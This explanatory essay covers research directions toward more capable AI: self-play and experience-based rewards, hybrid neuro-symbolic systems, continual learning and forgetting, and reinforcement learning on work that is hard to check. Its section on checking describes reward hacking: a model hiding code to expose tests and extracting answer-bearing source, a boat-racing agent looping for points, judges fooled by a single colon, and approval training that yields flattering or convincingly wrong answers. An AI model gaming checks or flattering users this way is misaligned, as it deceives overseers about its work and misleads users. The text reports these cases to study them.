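Silver's precedent is his own work on AlphaZero (2017), which beat the strongest programs at chess and Go without studying any human games. Its network looks at a position and gives a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the final result. A search then uses the network to explore possible continuations, which produces better move probabilities π. The program plays itself, records the result *z*, and adjusts the network to reduce

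(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ

The first term improves the network's estimate of who will win. The second trains the network to immediately choose the moves it previously found only by searching. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search provides better training.

Games suit this method unusually well because the rules provide a perfect simulator, each new game takes very little compute, and the winner is always clear. Self-play also matches the network with an opponent of equal strength, so even a beginner wins some games and can learn from them. A newly initialised network trained to write software would fail every test and learn nothing, like a model in RLVR whose attempts all fail. Pretraining solves this problem by giving the model a reasonable first attempt.

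In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that earlier reinforcement learning never extended from games to open-ended problems. They propose basing rewards on the measurable consequences of an agent's actions. A health assistant could use resting heart rate and hours of sleep, a language tutor exam results, and a system looking for stronger materials measured strength. People can also supply rewards if they report a consequence, such as whether a cake tasted good, rather than only judging the recipe. An expert who scores recipes in advance can't reward one whose strengths the expert doesn't recognise.

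A second network would translate a user's goal into a reward. For "improve my fitness", it might begin with

reward = w₁ × sleep + w₂ × steps − w₃ × resting heart rate

and adjust the weightings *w* when the user reports being satisfied or dissatisfied. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a great deal of learning.

Any such formula is only a stand-in for what the user wants. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points and never finished the race. Feedback might correct a fitness assistant that made a similar mistake, but only after it had given bad advice for a while.

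Real consequences are also slow to appear. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, which learned from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more, using a program to check them. If each of those attempts had taken a month, as a fitness plan might, a thousand copies working in parallel would have needed more than 8,000 years. An agent outside mathematics and games must therefore learn from far fewer attempts, or practise in a good enough model of the world.

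The case for skipping human data is that such data can also mislead. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago, which would explain physical events by spirits, and argue that only contact with the world could correct it. In June 2026 Sutton added that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. If this claim covers language models with a proof checker, the mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against it, because the checker evaluates what the model produces. The proofs fit Silver and Sutton's wider argument better, since automatic checks are the kind of reward the two researchers recommend.

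Much of their programme is already part of the current paradigm. Coding agents act in a real computing environment and learn from the results, and Beam's training used more chip-time for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton wrote that today's technology was a "sufficiently powerful foundation", which is hard to reconcile with what Sutton said a year later. Current systems do not learn in one continuous stream, because their training consists of separate attempts and ends before release.

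Neither new company has yet shown that starting without human data works outside games. Oak Lab is only months old. FutureSearch found no papers, benchmarks or demonstrations from Ineffable. Its median forecast for Ineffable's first public result is November 2027, and it gives a 51% chance that the first headline result will be in games or simulated environments. Such a result would add to AlphaZero's record but leave open whether the approach works outside such settings.

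### Combining networks with symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that neural networks cannot reliably apply a rule to every possible value. In one of his examples, a simple network learns to copy binary numbers by training only on even ones, which end in 0. It then fails on odd numbers because it has never had to produce a final 1. A person would probably guess the rule "output = input", and a program with a variable would follow it every time. Marcus wants hybrid systems that learn as networks do and handle variables as programs do.

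Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry divides the work between a language model and a symbolic engine. Suppose it has to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. The engine applies the rules of geometry to the known facts and lists everything that follows. If the result isn't among them, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as a line from the top of the triangle to the middle of the base. The engine can then prove that the two halves are identical, which completes the proof. The language model supplies the inventive step, but the engine derives everything else, so a bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

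In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose extending this approach to fields such as medicine and law. They argue that language models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming because those fields already have rigorous abstractions. In other fields, experts would first write down the concepts and their relations, for example in a graph that links drugs, proteins and diseases. Software would use the graph to generate training problems for a small specialised model, and another model would send each question to the right specialised model.

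This may explain why Astra improved so much more in mathematics than in medicinal chemistry. But mathematics and programming also have automatic checks, and it's unclear from this pattern alone whether the abstractions or the checks matter more. The rule-based AI of the 1970s failed because people had to write down a whole field, and its rules left out any expertise that doctors couldn't put into words. Language models could now do much of the writing, but somebody would still have to find their mistakes.

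Symbolic methods can be very cheap to run. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a system with no neural network that searches for short programs that reproduce the examples in a puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with a neural system that had won an earlier competition, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. The two methods evidently solve somewhat different puzzles, but the combined system still failed on most of them.

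Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million in March 2026, far less than AMI or Ineffable. Cao compares a language model to a very dense net that has some small holes however much data goes into it. In Cao's view, people keep revising a graph of concepts in their minds and can add new ones. Cao therefore wants a symbolic procedure that works with a language model and can change its concepts after deployment, when the model's weights are fixed.

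The company's main public example is a design for a 3D-printed sheet that is strong, light and flexible. Its system suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. But when two journalists at Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it suggested a similar design, and scientists had been publishing work on such lattices for decades. The example shows that the system can make a good suggestion, but not that it can invent a concept that a language model can't.

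The most impressive systems combining neural networks with symbolic methods have instead come from the leading laboratories. AlphaProof uses a symbolic program to check its proofs, and any coding agent can write a short program to copy odd numbers correctly. In these systems, the network generates the ideas, and symbolic programs test them or carry them out. Cao wants symbolic methods to help generate the ideas too, but no published result yet shows that this would find anything a language model with a good checker would miss.

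## Whether a deployed model can keep learning

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, whereas new employees usually keep getting better at a job for months. Hassabis, Sutskever, Karpathy and Tworek all say today's systems lack lasting learning. A model without it might do well on every benchmark and still make the same mistakes after six months at a firm.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of this ability, describes learning on the job with one formula. After an experience *e*, an agent updates

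(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

where θ is the model's weights and *s* is everything the harness keeps, such as the current context and saved notes. If the weights are frozen, only *s* can change. The dispute is over how much expertise *s* can hold.

### Four ways to learn a firm's habits

Suppose an accounting firm starts using an AI agent. The agent knows accounting, but it doesn't know that one client, a bakery chain, sends every invoice twice, or that one partner wants freight costs on a separate line. A new accountant would learn hundreds of such details in the first few months.

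The agent can learn them most quickly in context. When the partner corrects a spreadsheet, the correction is added to the model's context, and attention lets the model use it in the next spreadsheet. The model can use the correction only as long as the harness keeps it in context.

The agent could also write "bakery: check for duplicate invoices" in a file, and the harness could retrieve the note whenever the bakery's books come up. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero tattoos clues on his body because he can't form new memories. Notes can last for years, and people can read and correct them. But the harness has to find the right note when it's needed, and some expertise, such as knowing which discrepancies are worth a phone call, is hard to write down.

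With periodic retraining, the firm or the developer collects a month of corrected work and trains the model on it. The model might then spot a duplicate invoice without looking anything up. It would still need notes for anything that happened after the last training run.

Finally, the system could update its weights during use, so that each correction changes the model slightly, within seconds or overnight. Of the four options, this is the closest to how people learn, but it is also the hardest to supervise, because a mistaken correction changes the model before anyone has tested the result.

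### What agents with frozen weights have learned

An agent that does well in its tenth month may have been just as good in its first. To separate learning from ability, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system on a series of related problems, once with its history and once with a fresh start on every problem. They define the normalised gain as

gain = (r_history − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh)

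where *r* is the average reward. A system that scores 40 out of 100 with fresh starts and 55 with its history has a gain of 25%, because it has made up a quarter of the possible improvement.

Each of the six tasks has a hidden structure to discover. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It earns more reward if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names and the format of some columns changes, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

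| How the agent keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
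| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Agents with frozen weights therefore learn from experience, but they miss most of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. In their results, it did beat the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 did equally well. Agents often kept early, incorrect beliefs despite feedback. On a task about disease studies, no system learned much, although experts had judged the pattern learnable.

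*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on work that is more like a job. Experts wrote 120 tasks covering 89 professional roles. Each task has five assignments that build on one another. An agent works through all 120 tasks in order and keeps its notes from one task to the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the assignments at the first attempt. In a separate run that allowed one revision after feedback, it passed 47.7% and finished all five assignments in 28 tasks.

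These low scores don't necessarily mean that the agents learn poorly. To pass an assignment, an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27 items, and if it fails, it forfeits the rest of the task. In the run with feedback, Opus 5 passed 86% of the first assignments, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the second, third, fourth and fifth assignments it reached. Its pass rate therefore didn't fall steadily, though the tasks in which it reached later assignments may have been easier. None of the published runs removed the agent's notes between tasks for comparison, so we can't tell from them how much the notes helped. The harness clearly affected scores, since six models averaged 28.2% in one harness and 16.8% in another.

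*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) points out that an agent may improve at a familiar task by recovering knowledge from pretraining rather than by learning a new rule. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem by using unfamiliar games, which Astra mastered, but each game is short. The sequences in *Continual Learning Bench* contain only tens of problems, and Opus 5's longer run through *Continual Learning Exam* took 59 hours. None of these tests follows an agent through months of one job or includes the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2.

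### Can notes replace lasting learning?

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel described spending over a hundred hours building language-model tools for the show. The models were mediocre at tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and feedback did not make them better the next time. Patel's human editors improved by noticing many small things about what the audience liked.

Patel compares the situation to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who get one attempt each. After each failure, the teacher writes better instructions for the next student. No child would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. Patel also found that Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimisation it had worked hard to find, because the summary made during compaction had left out the reason for it. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a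 person by 2032, and has since moved that date earlier.

The saxophone example favours Patel's argument, because playing depends on muscles and hearing that no text can train. An accountant who inherits a thorough file from a predecessor starts ahead, but still won't have the predecessor's judgement. Patel's argument applies best to that difference in judgement.

Steven Byrnes makes a more fundamental argument in the LessWrong post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* and the discussion below it. Pretraining teaches a network to imitate people, whose brains change as they work. To imitate someone who has studied a problem for months, a network with frozen weights would have to reproduce the effect of millions of learning steps using only its temporary activations. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice and that real understanding has to be in the weights.

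Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. A newcomer can't understand a sentence about eigenvectors without understanding matrices, which in turn depend on other new concepts. A person would come to understand the textbooks over weeks. Byrnes predicts that the model would have to make sense of the same incomprehensible text each time it produced a token, with only one pass through its layers. Its own notes wouldn't help, because they would just be more text of the same kind.

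A commenter replies that the KV cache can serve the same purpose as updated weights. Once the model has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation, and later tokens can attend to the stored keys and values for that explanation instead of working it out again. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers. The commenter concedes that current models are bad at this and that training them to do it might be very inefficient.

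The theorems about intermediate steps don't settle the disagreement. They show that writing out steps removes the limit on sequential computation, but Byrnes already accepts that a model could carry out any computation this way without understanding it. The disagreement is over whether a model can write an explanation compact enough to use quickly, and nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it.

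Byrnes also cited mathematicians' view that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frames. The Unique Games proof has since weakened that evidence because it uses a completely new construction. The proof doesn't refute Byrnes, since a new construction can be made from familiar concepts.

The accountant's task is much easier than inventing linear algebra, because the firm's habits are new combinations of things the model already understands, such as invoices, clients and deadlines. Byrnes's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that frozen models could found a new science than that they could learn an ordinary office job.

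A long enough context could in principle hold all of the accountant's experience. An agent that takes in 20,000 tokens an hour would take in 20 million tokens over 1,000 hours, or about six months of work. At DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes per token, the main cache would take 18 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the memory of one H100 chip. But 20 million tokens is 20 times what a million-token context window can hold. Reading them once at Astra's list price would cost $200 before any discount for reused text, compared with 20 cents for a 20,000-token file of notes.

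The online essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests training models to write better notes. Its proposal amounts to a reward such as

reward = performance on later tasks − λ × length of notes

with λ setting the penalty for long notes. The later tasks would include both similar and unrelated ones, so that the model also learned when to ignore its notes. The author had not tested the idea. It would address Patel's complaint about lost details directly, because a summary that left out the reason for an optimisation would earn less if the model later undid it.

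### Why new training damages old skills

If notes aren't enough, the weights have to change, but a network that learns a new task can abruptly lose its ability to do an old one. Researchers identified this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

A model with two weights shows why. Suppose task A requires *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2, and training has found the solution (1, 1). Task B requires *w*₁ = 3. Training on B alone changes only *w*₁ and ends at (3, 1), where the sum is 4 and task A fails. The weights (3, −1) would satisfy both tasks, but they do no better on B than (3, 1), so training on B doesn't favour them. In the same way, a model later trained only on a firm's invoices could get worse at tax law, because that training doesn't penalise the loss of earlier knowledge.

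Researchers measure the damage by testing every task again at the end. If *R*ᵢ,ₖ is the score on task *k* after training on task *i*, and there are *K* tasks, then

backward transfer = (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ (R_K,ₖ − Rₖ,ₖ)

The sum runs over all tasks except the last, and a negative result means forgetting.

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new training data. In the two-weight model, including task A would lead training to a solution for both. But a firm that adapts somebody else's model rarely has the original training data. Self-distillation avoids this problem by using a copy of the earlier model as a teacher:

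loss = loss on new task + λ × difference from the earlier model's predictions

*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average scores of 57 to 65 for self-distillation across three sets of results on TRACE, a sequence of eight text tasks. Backward transfer, the average change in scores on earlier tasks after training on later ones, was only −1.0 to −1.3 points.

Holding a model close to its old predictions also makes it harder to correct. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The model learned tool use, financial questions and biology in turn, from 500 examples each. Self-distillation was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. But distillation did poorly on a second test, which used monthly changes to Wikipedia to measure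 whether a model could replace outdated facts. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, adapted best, though it was sensitive to noisy rewards. Jobs such as accounting require both abilities, because an accountant has to remember double-entry bookkeeping while replacing last year's tax rate with the current one.

Forgetting isn't confined to weights. In the same study, a method called GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's prompt, raised the finance score by almost 40% and then lost nearly all of the gain while learning biology. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) suggests that the fault lies in relying on a single prompt. It instead builds up a set of prompts and has a language model choose among them. Its results after the last of the same three subjects were:

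| Method | Gain on biology (points) | Change on earlier tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One evolving prompt (GEPA) | +4.6 | −11.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | +20.6 | −8.3 |
| A set of prompts | +19.5 | −0.3 |

Here, storing text worked as well as changing the weights for learning, and better for remembering. This is good evidence for the notes approach, but it covers only three short subjects, which is much less than months of work.

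### Updating weights with less damage

**Continual backpropagation** comes from Sutton's group. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed that networks trained on one task after another gradually lose the ability to learn. On a sequence of 2,000 image tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last. Their method keeps a running estimate of each unit's usefulness:

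u ← ηu + (1 − η) |h| Σ |w_out|

Here *h* is the unit's output, *w*_out are the weights that carry it onward, and η controls how slowly the estimate changes. Occasionally, the algorithm replaces a few of the least useful units with new random ones. The new units start with outgoing weights of zero, so they don't immediately disturb the rest of the network. With these replacements, the network stayed able to learn.

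This result concerns the ability to learn new tasks. The rule protects old skills only indirectly, by sparing units still in use, so the result doesn't establish Sutton's claim that the same ideas can cure forgetting. The networks were also tiny compared with a language model.

**Test-time training** adjusts some of the weights as the model reads:

W ← W − η ∇L(W; x)

where *L* is the error in predicting the text *x*, ∇*L* is its gradient, and η is the size of the step. The linear attention layers in Qwen3.5 already do something similar. Correcting what the matrix *S* holds for a key *k* amounts to one step of training to reduce the error between *S*ᵀ*k* and the value *v*:

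S ← S − η k(Sᵀk − v)ᵀ

In 2025 Arnuv Tandon and colleagues applied test-time training to models with 3 billion parameters, pretrained on 164 billion tokens. As the context grew to 128,000 tokens, the models' predictions improved as much as a full-attention transformer's, and at that length the models ran 2.7 times faster. The method handles long documents impressively, but the adjusted weights last only as long as the document. In-place TTT, the version tested on Qwen3-8B, also resets the weights between inputs, so it can't accumulate expertise. Keeping the changes would bring back the risk of forgetting.

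**Memory layers** spread knowledge over a large table of learned keys and values, of which the model uses only a few for each token. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues trained only the entries that new text used heavily and other text rarely used:

vᵢ ← vᵢ − η ∂L/∂vᵢ, for the selected entries *i* only

"Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning" tested a method that stores new facts by updating only a few entries in a model's memory table. A model with 1.3 billion parameters was taught new facts and then tested on unrelated questions. Its score fell by 89% after fine-tuning of all the weights, but by only 11% with this method, which taught the new facts equally well. This is some of the clearest evidence that forgetting is avoidable. However, an accountant's judgement is harder to store in a few table entries than a fact is.

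**Adapters** leave the original weights alone and add a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

*B* and *A* are narrow matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than *W*. For one of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's expert matrices, which has 7,168 by 3,072 entries, an adapter 16 columns wide would need about 164,000 numbers instead of 22 million. Each firm could have its own adapter, and removing it would restore the original model exactly. But an adapter in use can still interfere with old knowledge. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, adapters reduced the score on unrelated questions by 71%.

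Training an adapter normally takes many steps. Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026, uses a second network to produce an adapter from a document almost at once. In a test with details hidden in long texts, it stored the details almost perfectly, even when the text was more than four times as long as the base model's context window. A commenter cited this to Byrnes as a sign of progress, but Byrnes did not accept it as real continual learning.

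The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people commonly assume. The experiments support this for storing facts, but they use models hundreds of times smaller than V4-Pro and don't show skill accumulating over months. One practical reason to prefer notes is that when the developer releases a better model, a firm can reuse its notes but would have to retrain its adapter.

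### Retraining often instead

Two replies to Patel's essay argue that ordinary training could be enough if it is done often. An *AI 2027* author, who helped write that scenario of rapid AI progress, expects developers to fine-tune models on data from real jobs every week, and eventually every day. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is also how reinforcement learning works. Greenblatt thinks models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but considers both differences of degree. Greenblatt also thinks that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that no one has yet turned this into an easy-to-use product.

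Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has retrained its model as often as every five hours on data from customers' sessions. Retraining can also work over much longer periods if the task is narrow. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of Bosch data, covering 25 product configurations, to test models that predict when machines need maintenance. Methods designed for continual learning lowered cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. The models tested were not language models, and a machine's later condition shows whether a prediction was right, which is a clearer signal than most office work gives.

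Retraining one model for everyone also can't teach it one firm's habits. Another firm may want freight costs included in the price of goods, and neither would want its clients' details to appear in the other's work. Developers could plausibly retrain the shared model on what most firms have in common and keep each firm's own habits and client details in notes or private adapters. This would stay within the current paradigm, since it needs no new learning rule.

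### How much data learning takes

A system could keep learning for years and still learn very slowly, so data efficiency (the amount of experience needed to reach a given level of skill) is a separate issue. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by age 20, or roughly 300 million tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, about 110,000 times as many.

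This comparison leaves out everything that people learn without words. If the eyes send the brain a megabyte per second, a 20-year-old has received about 400 terabytes of visual data, three times the size of V4-Pro's training text. But much of that data is repetitive, and blind people learn language and accounting without it.

Computation gives a different picture. Greenblatt puts a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations, an estimate that could be wrong by a large factor. A common approximation for training a transformer is

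operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

For V4-Pro this gives 9.7 × 10²⁴, only about 32 times the human figure. Per token, the model used about 3,400 times less computation than a person, although some of the brain's computation also went to seeing and moving. Developers have had plenty of text but limited computing power, so they had good reason to use little computation on each token. Some of the gap in data efficiency may reflect that choice rather than a fixed limit of the design.

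Quick learning in context also makes the comparison less one-sided. A pretrained model that meets a new task is more like an educated adult than a newborn, and Astra needed fewer actions than people to learn the ARC-AGI-3 games. On this view, the developer pretrains the model once, and each new task may then need only a few examples. This argument is most convincing when the task resembles something in the training data, and Byrnes's linear algebra example is meant to show where it would fail.

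The gap matters most when experience is scarce. A firm closes its books 12 times a year, and a good accountant learns something each time. A training method that needed 1,000 examples would take 83 years to learn from that firm alone. As Patel points out, copies of a model can pool what they learn, so an AI working at 1,000 firms would have 1,000 examples within a month. Pooling would teach it how firms in general close their books, but it would still get only 12 examples a year of any one firm's habits.

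## Whether skill extends to work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, so it works much better on tasks that can be checked quickly. It has made models very strong at mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. Most jobs also include work that software can't check. At an accounting firm, an accountant soon finds out whether a client's totals reconcile, but the partners may wait years to learn whether taking on that client was wise, and they may never agree about it. A model that was weak at all such hard-to-check work would fall short of human level.

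### Delay, dispute and cost

A proof checker or a set of software tests returns the same verdict every time, usually within minutes and at very little cost. Other work lacks at least one of these advantages. The results of hiring someone take a year or more to emerge, and by then many other things have affected them. Competent judges disagree about design. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI agents on freelance projects, reports that evaluators agreed 57% of the time when asked which of two agents had done better or whether they had tied. Chance alone would give 33%.

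Human judgement also takes a lot of time. Deciding whether a project in the index was acceptable took three evaluators about 11 minutes each. Reflection's reinforcement learning run for Beam generated more than 100 million attempts. Judging that many at the same rate would take about 57 million hours, or 28,000 people working full-time for a year.

Models can cheat even when their work is checked automatically. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

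A training algorithm rewards a trick that passes the check as much as it rewards a real solution. Suppose a model solves a task in 1% of its attempts and fools the checker in another 3%. Three quarters of the rewarded attempts are then tricks, and training makes the tricks more common. Random mistakes by the checker do less harm, because they contain no pattern for the model to learn. Their main effect is to slow training down.

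### Substitutes for an answer key

One substitute is a **rubric**, a written list of criteria with points for each. For HealthBench, a 2025 test from OpenAI, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading 5,000 medical conversations. A rubric turns a vague question ("is this good advice?") into many narrower ones, such as whether the answer tells someone with chest pain to seek emergency care. The score is roughly

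score = points earned / points available

A model can earn a rubric's points without doing the job well. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for their freelance projects but dropped them because a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

A **model judge** is a language model that grades another model's work, with or without a rubric. It costs far less than an expert and can read millions of attempts, but it has weaknesses that a model in training can find. Yulai Zhao and colleagues showed in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that some judges would mark an answer correct even if it contained only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:".

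A **learned reward model** is a network that gives each answer a score *r*. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

matches the choices people made. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has read. Its scores become less reliable as training pushes the model towards answers unlike those in the comparisons.

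Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one fixed reward model stand in for human opinion, so that they always knew the true score, and trained other reward models to imitate it. When they used an imitation to choose the best of many answers, the true improvement followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers had moved from the original model's usual ones, and α and β are constants. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance, although the imitation's own score keeps rising. Larger reward models with more data delayed the decline.

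People also make mistakes when they judge a model's answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards, and concluded that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made a model's answers more convincing but no more accurate. After this training, people with a few minutes to check the answers approved wrong ones more often, by 24 percentage points on a reading test and 18 on programming problems.

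All these methods can improve a model if developers use them in moderation. Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model changes, or penalise it for moving too far from its starting point, though such a penalty limits how much it can learn. Models have improved so much at mathematics and programming partly because developers could keep training them against a check that was hard to game, whereas training against a rubric or reward model stops helping sooner.

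### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index shows how far models have nevertheless come. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers and bought samples of work they had already done for clients. They added some projects from other sources and filtered the collection to 240, in fields including animation, architecture, product design, music and data analysis. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9. The median cost was $200 and the mean was $633.

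An agent receives the brief and the files, and three evaluators compare its output with the professional's work. The output passes if a majority judge that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work and that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's version. It can have small flaws if the professional's version has similar ones.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 passed 1.7%. The projects Manus passed were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so they were mostly cheaper ones. Many failures were basic, with corrupt or empty files in about 18% of deliverables. Another common problem was incomplete work, which affected 36% of deliverables, including a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Agents often couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a building from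 several angles or playing a game.

*Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for its November 2026 model, reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. If these are shares of all 240 projects, Fable 5.2 passed 99, Opus 5.5 passed 51 and Astra passed 50. The one-project gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra could be chance, but Fable 5.2's lead is much too large for that. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%.

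A client who used Fable 5.2 on these projects without checking the results would get unacceptable work about three times in five, so its score of 41.3% does not mean that it could replace 41% of freelancers. Passes may also become harder to judge as the work improves. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less often and take longer to check. Evaluators agreed on 94% of verdicts in 2025, but agreement was easy then because nearly everything failed. Two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time.

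The index also leaves out a lot of remote work, including tutoring and other work that depends on talking to the client, project management and other teamwork, and long-term roles. Most legal work is missing because it involves private information. Mazeika and colleagues dropped content writing because models could already do much of it, which makes the test harder for AI. More importantly here, they removed any work whose quality takes time to show, such as improving a website's position in search results. The remaining projects are hard for software to check, but a person can judge each one in about 20 minutes, so the index provides no evidence about work that nobody can judge for a year.

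### Office work and research judgement

Anthropic's page also includes tests of business workflows, computer use and other office work:

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% | – |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 31.4% | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5% | 81.5% |
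| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work), rubric | 61.5% | 66.1% | 61.2% | 52.0% | 61.8% |
| AA-Briefcase, head-to-head rating | 1669 | 1785 | 1800 | 1569 | 1611 |

Opus 5.5 scores 87% on the test of operating a computer but only 21% on whole projects, so operating a computer is no longer the main obstacle. The two rows for AA-Briefcase show how much results depend on the grading method. Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon are within 0.6 points of each other on the rubric. In head-to-head comparisons, Opus 5.5 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 189 points, which on the usual scale means winning about three times out of four. The rubric scores therefore reflect little of what the judges preferred in Opus 5.5's work.

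METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement about AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. For both to be true, the bar must be lower than real usefulness. Models are therefore improving at this work, but from a low level, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

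The result on philosophical arguments also matters for training, because developers who want to train models on hard-to-check work would like other models to judge it. If models score arguments less well than people do, they are least dependable as judges of the work developers most need them to judge.

In June, METR (2026) had seen similar weaknesses in Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some software tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested before, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

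OpenAI's internal records also suggest that people still do the least checkable part of research. The company's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), says OpenAI now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, researchers gave agents more work across the stages of research between January and August, but rarely gave them high-level planning. That could reflect the agents' limits or the researchers' preferences. The Rundown AI adds that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and that OpenAI's success charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. That omission probably makes agents look better, because hard-to-judge work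 is the most likely to have an uncertain outcome.

Better measurements will be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, calculates that having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If each task took a working year, the total would be 200,000 hours.

### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

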